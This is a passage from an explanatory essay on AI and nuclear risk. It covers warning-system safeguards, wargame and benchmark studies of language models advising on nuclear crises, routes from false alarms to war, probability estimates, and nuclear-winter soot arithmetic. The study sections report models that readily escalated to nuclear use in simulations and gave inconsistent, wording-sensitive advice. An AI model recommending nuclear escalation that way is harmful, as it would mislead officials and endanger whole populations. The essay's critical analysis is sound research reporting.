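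This is one of the better proposals, because the most dangerous errors may arise from connections between systems. A review could find that a satellite program and a radar program share a model, or that a president's briefing includes an unattributed chatbot summary. It would need reviewers who understand both nuclear operations and AI, and few people do. It would also have to be repeated often, since developers may update the software several times between reviews. If a government keeps the findings secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it has acted on them.

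Higgins recommends better AI-focused crisis channels between nuclear powers. They would be most useful in a slow confrontation, or for explaining an accidental launch. They would help less with a sudden missile alarm, because a government would deny attacking whether or not it had.

Higgins also proposes that officials should always be able to check AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems should still work if the AI fails. The second measure would be especially valuable if crews practised it, because an officer who regularly works from the sensor data without AI is more likely to notice when the AI's conclusion does not match the data.

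Most of these safeguards help in a crisis only if people have time to apply them. At the Federation's meeting, one panellist argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people takes time and imposes restraint. Military plans, however, often aim to speed up decisions. In 2025 General Cotton told Congress that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

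Because it has submarines at sea, the United States could gain far more time by giving up launch under attack. This would protect against false warnings from any cause, including errors that no test or review had found, but it would not stop a leader from acting on false intelligence in a slower crisis.

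## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

An officer who uses a chatbot to make sense of a warning may also ask it what to do next. Two early studies, both from 2024, tested how language models act in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries in a wargame. The models escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis without nuclear options to 214 national security experts and to several OpenAI models. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices, but they could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results don't reliably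 show what current models would advise.

### Models as rival leaders

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

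The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other has a much larger army and a leader who likes to take risks. The scenarios include a race for rare minerals, a plot to overthrow the government and a report that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear first strike.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from a ladder of 30 options adapted from one devised by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven are diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps. The top ten are nuclear, and the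 highest is an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target with a battlefield weapon. In 16 games, at least one side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Three times, a model's move became all-out nuclear war. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

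| Model (14 games each) | Reached tactical use or higher | Reached threats to cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly, though the models sometimes fought less hard. Payne's finding that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal is worded slightly too strongly, because 45 times (about 7 per cent of all actions) a model chose to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

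GPT-5.2's behaviour depended most on the setting. It reached the tactical rung in one of the six games without a deadline, and lost every one of those games it played against another model. In the eight games with a fixed final turn, it reached that rung every time and won six. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

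This matters for missile warning, which always comes with a deadline. A model tested only in crises without deadlines might look safer than it is. But in Payne's study, the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes, such as the survival of the government. He acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes.

The first-strike scenario comes closest to a false warning. In it, the models are told that the enemy may launch within hours and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In one game, Gemini responded with all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by pulling its forces back, writing that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the very war it was trying to prevent. Claude later escalated in that game too, and won. These games show that two models can respond to the same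 alarming report in opposite ways, but two games are far too few to show that one model is better at doubting a warning.

### How much the rules explain

The rules of the game favoured escalation. On each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding usually meant losing territory. A side that gained enough territory won outright. An all-out nuclear attack could also win the game if the other side did not launch one on the same turn, whereas a real attacker would have to expect retaliation. According to the first-strike briefing, success required "decisive nuclear action". *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation questioned whether the design encouraged escalation.

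The rules almost certainly influenced the models' choices, and they go a long way towards explaining why the concessions went unused. But all three models played under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the differences between them. GPT-5.2 held back through whole games, even though it was losing territory as a result.

Simulated accidents also raised the totals. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher. These accidents produced two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the study's totals count these accidents as the model's own behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the charts.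 Payne explains the accidents clearly in the text, but in some footnotes he still writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

The figure for tactical use has a similar weakness because it does not separate accidental strikes from chosen ones. An accident could turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, the next rung on the escalation ladder. The figure also seems to include some threats. Threatening cities is higher on the ladder than a tactical strike, so a game in which a model made that threat but never fired would apparently count as nuclear use. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true number of games with nuclear use could be a few lower than 20.

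These qualifications make the exact percentages less reliable than they look in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, which omits them. They would not overturn the finding that the models readily used nuclear weapons in this game. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science published *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result.

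### Models as advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models in a role closer to advising an official than to playing a head of state. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They told each model that it was an adviser on nuclear decisions and had to recommend one action from a list.

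Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest concern arms control, stopping other countries from building nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

The escalation scenarios offer five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, and rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate.

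| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat | Recommended nuclear use | All five runs gave the same answer | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
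| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

*The first two columns are shares of escalation answers, and the last two are shares of escalation prompts.*

The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. The lowest rate was for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and the highest was for GLM, from China's Zhipu AI.

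GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. As an adviser it almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but as a leader it reached the tactical rung in 9 of its 14 games. The number of turns in a game cannot explain this difference, because at the benchmark's rate of less than one answer in 10,000, a game of about average length (16 turns) would include a nuclear strike less than once in 600 games. The scoring, the role and the hostility that builds up over many turns probably explain most of it, though neither study tested them separately. Payne's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a model would tell an official who asked for advice.

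The benchmark's more worrying result is that models often answered the same prompt differently. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, the answers included both "no escalation" and a nuclear threat or strike.

The method accounts for some of this inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options on each run, although the models showed only a small preference for particular positions in the escalation scenarios. They also used a temperature setting that lets a model's answers vary. A lower temperature would probably make the answers more repeatable, but it would hide how close the choice was. Unanimity is also a strict test, and on 67 per cent of the prompts at least four of the five runs gave the same answer.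 Still, a user who asks once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

A model can give consistent answers without being restrained. Gemini's answers were the most consistent, and it recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use the most. A model's advice in a crisis is also not a reliable guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Each of the eight models advised countries against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

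### The country and the wording

Changing only the name of the country being advised had a large effect on the models' advice. Averaged across the models, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for Russia and France, 14 per cent for Britain, 12 per cent for China, 11 per cent for India and Israel, and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM had the widest gap, with 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States.

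This may reflect real policy rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a sample of responses that Jensen and colleagues read, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But an American analyst might ask a model to play North Korea to guess what Pyongyang will do. The model's readiness to make nuclear threats could then reflect North Korean policy, or only the way people write about North Korea. The benchmark cannot distinguish the two, and the analyst probably couldn't either.

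Adding sentences to the scenario had a smaller effect. The researchers tested each scenario with and without two extra sentences, one stating that analysts saw a threat to the country's survival and the other that some officials favoured a strategic (high-yield) nuclear strike. The additions raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations from 16 to 24 per cent, GPT-5.2's from 13 to 17 per cent and GLM's from 21 to 25 per cent. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

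The researchers always added the sentences in pairs, so their results don't show which one made the difference. The finding is still relevant to real use, because both are the kind of thing a crisis briefing would contain. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) also got different decisions from models by rewording the description of a military crisis, or just by asking again. Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

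### What counts as a good answer

The benchmark does not define correct answers, so a rate of 23 per cent is not an error rate, and ERNIE's 8 per cent does not mean it is the better adviser. Many human officials might also recommend a nuclear threat if an enemy had already destroyed half of their country's nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the scenarios, but they list this as a task for future research.

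The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts playing them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. By comparison, the models in Payne's game look unusually aggressive, although the human players had different rules and did not need to gain territory every turn. Members of the public can be much less restrained. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers. A fair comparison would give the same scenarios and rules to models and to people who have held the relevant jobs.

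Both studies also leave out the most important option in a false alarm, which is to check whether the report is true. Payne's ladder has no step for checking intelligence. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not let a model ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. When they reran a small sample of prompts with "none of the above" added, the models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, most of which combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. At least one of two reviewers thought that 28 of the 40 matched the model's usual answer, and both thought so for 20. The fixed list therefore gives a rough idea of what a model would recommend but leaves out the conditions, which may be the most useful part of the advice.

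### What carries over to real use

Neither study had people decide what to do with a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials overloaded with information would come to follow a model's suggestions with little thought, and the experiments on automation bias give some support to that fear. The models in all of these studies were general-purpose. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers, so it would need its own tests, as would newer models.

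The models' inconsistency and sensitivity to wording are the findings most likely to matter in practice, because they do not depend on an artificial scoring system. If two officers asked the same model about the same crisis, it might advise one to avoid escalating and the other to threaten nuclear war, with a well-written justification each time. They would notice the problem if they compared answers, but an officer with only one answer could not tell from it that the model was inconsistent.

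Caveats in the answer may not help much either. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. An official could easily take the caveat as a sign that the recommendation was cautious.

Because the wording of a prompt affects the models' advice, an earlier mistake can affect it too. Suppose a briefing repeats an AI-written report's false claim that an enemy's move threatens national survival, and adds that some officials favour a strategic nuclear strike. If an officer pastes both statements into a chatbot, the benchmark suggests that some models will become more likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike. The officer may then treat the recommendation as a second reason for alarm, even though it is based on the same false claim.

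An organisation that insisted on using such advice could reduce the danger by asking the model the same question many times, varying the order of the options and removing alarming phrases, and then showing officials the full range of answers. This would help them spot an unstable recommendation but not a false report, because every run would start from the same false information.

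## How a mistaken belief could grow into nuclear war

A false warning or report does harm only when somebody acts on it. A government may retaliate because it wrongly thinks it is under attack, or strike first because it wrongly expects an attack. A smaller mistake, such as one about a ship's cargo, may lead it to start a conventional fight that later turns nuclear. People have much more time to discover the mistake in some of these cases than in others.

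### Retaliation against an attack that is not happening

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes a country that launches nuclear weapons in what it mistakenly believes is a counterattack. This would happen only if several people got it wrong within half an hour. Duty officers would have to fail to explain the alarm, and senior officers would have to think it serious enough to bring in the president. The president would then have to believe the alarm and choose to fire before the expected impact.

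These checks may be weaker in a crisis. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their paper, Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD worked during the Cold War. NORAD gave about equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and warnings from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. Intelligence that war was likely could therefore replace a second sensor. In a crisis, NORAD was also ready to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it. Russia's system could reportedly send a missile attack signal on radar data alone, though with stricter criteria for identifying the targets.

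These accounts are decades old, and the current rules are secret. If a rule like NORAD's is still in force, a false intelligence report written with AI could count as one of the two confirmations it requires.

Time matters because officers can usually explain a false alarm if they have long enough. Barrett and colleagues assume that this takes about 3.5 minutes on average, and that the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained falls exponentially:

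chance still unexplained = e^(−minutes available ÷ average minutes needed)

About 1.4 per cent of false alarms would remain unexplained after 15 minutes, compared with 24 per cent after five minutes. Russian leaders would probably have no time at all to assess a warning of a missile from a nearby submarine.

If AI halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, the five-minute figure would fall from 24 to about 6 per cent. But if commanders used the faster software as a reason to decide in five minutes instead of 15, the harm from the lost time would far outweigh the benefit of the software.

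### Striking first

A leader who mistakenly expects an attack may want to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before it starts. Radar can't check this belief because it is about the enemy's intentions, but analysts can question the evidence for it, and commanders can tell the leader how many enemy weapons would survive a first strike. The leader can also wait, raise the alert level or call his opponent. Striking first makes sense only if he thinks that war is unavoidable and that going first would spare much of his country.

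Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* includes training exercises among the events that a government could misread. In November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, advised against raising the Western alert in response. Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes how John F. Kennedy's military chiefs pressed him in 1962 to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a blockade and secret diplomacy.

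A leader can wait more easily if he is confident that his forces would survive an attack, so Shanahan worries about AI that could track those forces. Satellites can photograph mobile launchers on land, so these are probably more exposed than submarines.

Even very good tracking would leave an attacker with a large risk of retaliation. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all five would be about 59 per cent. A single surviving American submarine could fire around 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

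However, the fear of losing these forces can be dangerous even if nobody can find them. A government that doubts they would survive may plan to launch on warning, or give more officers authority to fire. Either would make a false alarm more likely to end in a launch. A mistaken belief about what the enemy's AI can do could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war before any sensor fails.

Military planners also want to stop missiles before they leave the ground, an approach they call "left of launch". The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and air or missile strikes on launchers. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that when the United States made such strikes part of missile defence, it was in effect describing a first-strike capability. Russia and China could reasonably see it that way. A government that finds an intruder in its command network may not be able to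 tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its missiles.

These operations depend on predicting a launch. The New Republic reports that an AI product from the American company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That average is weak evidence of how well it would predict something as rare as a nuclear attack. Better analysis could also prevent a mistake. Company officials told Politico that Rhombus had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

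Barrett advises the United States to consider visible changes to its forces that would make them less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate (summarised in Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020). Some American planners would object, because weapons that can destroy Russian missiles might limit the damage once a war had begun. But the advice makes sense if the greater danger is a Russian leader who wrongly thinks he is about to lose his forces.

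AI could also be the reason for an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking. Leaders who thought AGI would let a rival dominate them might go to war to stop the rival from getting it. A false report about a laboratory's progress could start such a war. The argument is speculative, and the war need not be nuclear.

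### A clash that escalates

A conventional clash usually allows more time, but it also gives people more chances to escalate. Commanders first decide whether to act on the false report. The other side then decides whether to shoot back, and both governments decide whether to send reinforcements or stop. Later they may have to decide whether to attack bases, radars or satellites that also serve nuclear forces, and eventually whether to use a nuclear weapon. Even after one nuclear explosion, the other side could choose not to respond with nuclear weapons.

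Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down how smaller wars could lead to a war between great powers:

rate of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × chance that efforts to calm it fail

Nuclear war would need at least one more step. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, two great powers would have been involved from the start, so only the later steps to nuclear war would have remained.

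Small increases in risk at several steps can produce a large increase overall. If a chain has four steps and AI doubles the chance of each, the overall chance rises sixteenfold. Kempkey and colleagues think AI may draw great powers into more conflicts and leave them less time to defuse them, though they note that it could also help manage crises. They stress that they are judging the direction of these changes, not their size.

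They also warn against taking too much comfort from the Cold War, when no proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers. They think this was partly because leaders could talk to each other and had hours to decide. AI-assisted targeting could shorten that time, and forged messages could make communication between leaders less reliable.

Recent crises are somewhat reassuring. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, and the Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into the country. NATO governments waited for more evidence, which pointed to a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

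### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might also give up human control deliberately, to make a threat more believable. A nuclear-armed country may assume that a threat against it is a bluff, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer set to launch automatically would do so regardless of the consequences.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people would find a nuclear threat more convincing if an AI system, rather than a leader, controlled the launch. The scenario is set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect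 a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers.

| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | Higher |
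| 117 British members of Parliament, 2024 | No difference, about 39% for both threats | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary threat. The second survey used milder wording and omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to explain. They thought both threats equally likely to lead to nuclear use, but were more willing to give in to the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The sample was small, and each politician saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to answer the two differently.

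The participants also learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on. Real leaders might not know whether such a system was on, and a government could claim to have one without building it. The experiments are evidence that automated threats might work, but they don't show that any government plans to make them. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation, whereas a system like the one in the experiments could protect an aggressor. They do not recommend building such a system.

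A false warning alone could be enough to trigger a launch. In the earlier invented example, satellites produced two false alarms a year. A system that fired on satellite data alone would have about a 15 per cent chance of launching by mistake during a one-month crisis. Requiring confirmation from an independent radar would reduce this to about 1 in 6,000, but only to about 1 in 60 if the two sensors shared a model.

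### Estimating the probability

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often the United States or Russia would retaliate against an attack that was not happening. In simplified form, their calculation is:

serious false alarms a year × chance that officers treat one as an attack × chance that the leader launches

They took the number of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, when each year had either zero or two threat assessment conferences. They assumed that a US–Russian crisis most likely happens about once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days. For crisis periods, they also counted lesser alarms that officers could not explain in time.

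There is almost no evidence on whether a leader would launch in response to a false warning. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a formula for events that have never happened, in which *n* opportunities without a launch give an average estimate of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). For calm periods they counted one opportunity, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives a probability of one in three. For crises they counted none, which gives one in two. These figures reflect the lack of data more than evidence that leaders are so ready to launch.

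Suppose a country has two serious false alarms a year for 37 years, and officers never treat one as an attack. The same formula gives a 1 in 76 chance that they will treat the next one as an attack. Multiplying two alarms a year by 1/76 and then by 1/3 gives a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year.

The full model used 10,000 random combinations of the inputs to show how uncertain the answer is.

| Assumption | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90% range |
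|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to these ranges and the overall trends than to any single figure. The model is more useful for comparing policies. For instance, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts reduced the median in the first row from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent in the model, because leaders would have more time.

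Expert forecasts give lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the probability at 5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. An article listed by Harvard's Belfer Center also gives 5 per cent for experts, but it appears to report the same survey.

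Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' figure is about 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent. Barrett and colleagues' medians add up to about 17 per cent over the same period if leaders might launch at any time, and 6 per cent if they would launch only in a crisis. The gap is larger than it looks, because the experts were considering every kind of nuclear war, while the Barrett model covers only one route to war between two countries. The forecasts seem to me a more plausible rough guide than the model's higher figures, but nobody can check forecasts of such a rare event against a long record.

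No one has measured how much AI adds to these probabilities. NORAD stopped publishing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, and governments keep secret much of what AI does in their warning systems. AI could also raise some parts of the calculation and lower others, for example by reducing the number of alarms while making officers more likely to believe the ones that remain. The estimates already span a 350-fold range without AI, so a doubling of the risk would be impossible to detect.

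### Why a leader would probably wait

A leader who receives a lone warning in a calm period is very unlikely to launch. Launching would probably get his own country destroyed in retaliation, and if he has submarines at sea, he can wait and still be able to strike back. He would also wonder why the enemy would invite its own destruction when there was no crisis.

Leaders have been cautious in practice. Yeltsin did not launch in 1995. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If the chance of launching in a calm period were one in 100 instead of one in three, the risk in the simplified example would fall from 0.9 per cent a year to about 0.03 per cent.

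This argument is weaker when the leader doubts that his forces would survive, or already expects war because of a conventional clash or false intelligence. It fails if a computer makes the decision. AI could also make a false alarm more likely to coincide with false intelligence, because both warning systems and intelligence reports may use it.

### How the route affects the size of the war

A leader retaliating against an imagined all-out attack would probably launch a large strike. He would expect to lose his missile silos and perhaps his ability to send orders, so he would have little reason to hold back his silo-based missiles. A warning of a single missile might lead to a smaller response, or to none.

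A first strike meant to disarm the enemy would also be large, but many of its targets would be silos and bases far from big cities. The retaliation might burn more cities, since the victim would gain little by firing at empty silos.

A conventional clash could lead to a nuclear war of almost any size. The war might end after one weapon was used against a ship or an airfield, or continue until both sides were attacking cities. Barrett and colleagues estimate only the chance of a launch, not how many weapons would follow or how many cities would burn.

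## Smoke, sunlight and the dispute over nuclear winter

A nuclear war's effect on the climate depends mainly on what burns. Warheads that hit missile silos in open country would produce much less soot than the same warheads over cities. Nuclear winter is the global cooling and dimming that would follow if enough soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the dry and stable layer of air above the weather. Researchers largely agree on what a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would do, but they disagree about how much would reach it. For one much-studied scenario of nuclear war between India and Pakistan, their estimates differ by a factor of about 25.

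### From a burning city to the stratosphere

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite paper, fabric and wood several kilometres away. The blast then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, notes that these secondary fires played a large part at Hiroshima. But the blast can also blow out flames or bury fuel under rubble.

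If enough fires burn close together in light winds, they can merge into a firestorm. Hot air rises in one huge column and draws in wind from all sides, which keeps the fire in place while it burns nearly everything inside. With less fuel or more wind, a conflagration, which is a fire with a moving front, is more likely.

Researchers who studied the firestorms of the Second World War concluded in 1965 that such a fire needs at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings alight at once, winds below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. These limits are rough because they come from a handful of cities, and the fuel limit is just the estimate for Hiroshima. At Nagasaki, where hills blocked some of the heat and there was probably less to burn, the fire covered only about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima.

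The height smoke reaches determines how long it lasts. In the troposphere, the lower layer where weather happens, rain and snow remove most smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so fine particles can stay there for years. The stratosphere begins at about 7 kilometres near the poles and 16 to 18 kilometres near the equator, so a plume tall enough to enter it over Moscow might fall well short over Mumbai. Moisture can push the plume several kilometres higher, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in the rising smoke, but the resulting rain can also wash soot out.

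Soot that reaches only the upper troposphere may still rise into the stratosphere, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, when smoke rose from about 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. Once in the stratosphere, soot spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight that would otherwise have warmed the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates from the cooler surface, so less rain falls.

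### The soot calculation

The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product of five numbers:

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel burned × soot per kilogram of fuel burned × share lofted

Take Hiroshima as an example. The firestorm covered 11.65 square kilometres, with about 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Suppose that all of it burned and that each kilogram produced 20 grams of soot, the figure that the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and his colleagues used in 2019. Suppose also that rain removed a fifth of the soot and the rest reached the stratosphere, as Toon's group assumed in earlier work. The calculation is then:

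11,650,000 m² × 39 kg/m² × 1 × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 7.3 million kg

That is about 7,300 tonnes, so 100 such fires would put about 0.7 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, or 0.7 teragrams (Tg), the unit scientists usually use. The table shows the results for other values from the literature.

| 100 fires, each of 11.65 km² | Soot produced | Soot reaching the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Dense city: 160 kg of fuel per m², all burned, 20 g of soot per kg, 80% lofted | 3.7 Tg | 3.0 Tg |
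| Hiroshima: 39 kg, all burned, 20 g, 80% lofted | 0.9 Tg | 0.7 Tg |
| Hiroshima's fuel with measured soot from building fires: 39 kg, all burned, 7.7 g, 28% lofted | 0.35 Tg | 0.1 Tg |
| Sparse city: 10 kg, half burned, 7.7 g, 5% lofted | 0.04 Tg | 0.002 Tg |

The area burned is the same in every row, but the top result is more than 1,000 times the bottom one. None of the rows is a forecast. They also treat the five numbers as independent, but denser fuel produces a hotter fire, which lifts its smoke higher, so doubling the fuel can more than double the soot in the stratosphere.

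### Estimates since 1983

Paul Crutzen and John Birks first proposed in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) describes how Toon, Turco and others then extended the idea to worldwide cooling. Their 1983 paper became known as TTAPS, from the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan.

In the main TTAPS scenario, with 5,000 megatons of explosions, fires burned 12,000 square kilometres of city centres and 230,000 square kilometres of other urban land. The National Academies calculate that the urban fires in this scenario produced about 46 Tg of soot, of which only 3.5 Tg reached the stratosphere. TTAPS predicted that temperatures far inland would fall to between −15 and −25 °C.

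The model behind that prediction treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. Three-dimensional models soon produced much milder results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider estimated that summer temperatures on northern land would drop by about 5 to 15 °C, an outcome some people called "nuclear autumn". In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) concludes that the follow-up studies weakened the most extreme forecasts but still indicated catastrophic cooling after a superpower war.

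In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia. Most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and the cooling was regional, which embarrassed some of the theory's supporters. The fires were a weak test of the theory because scattered oil wells do not burn as a firestorm. They did show that even a great deal of black smoke will not cause widespread cooling unless it rises far enough.

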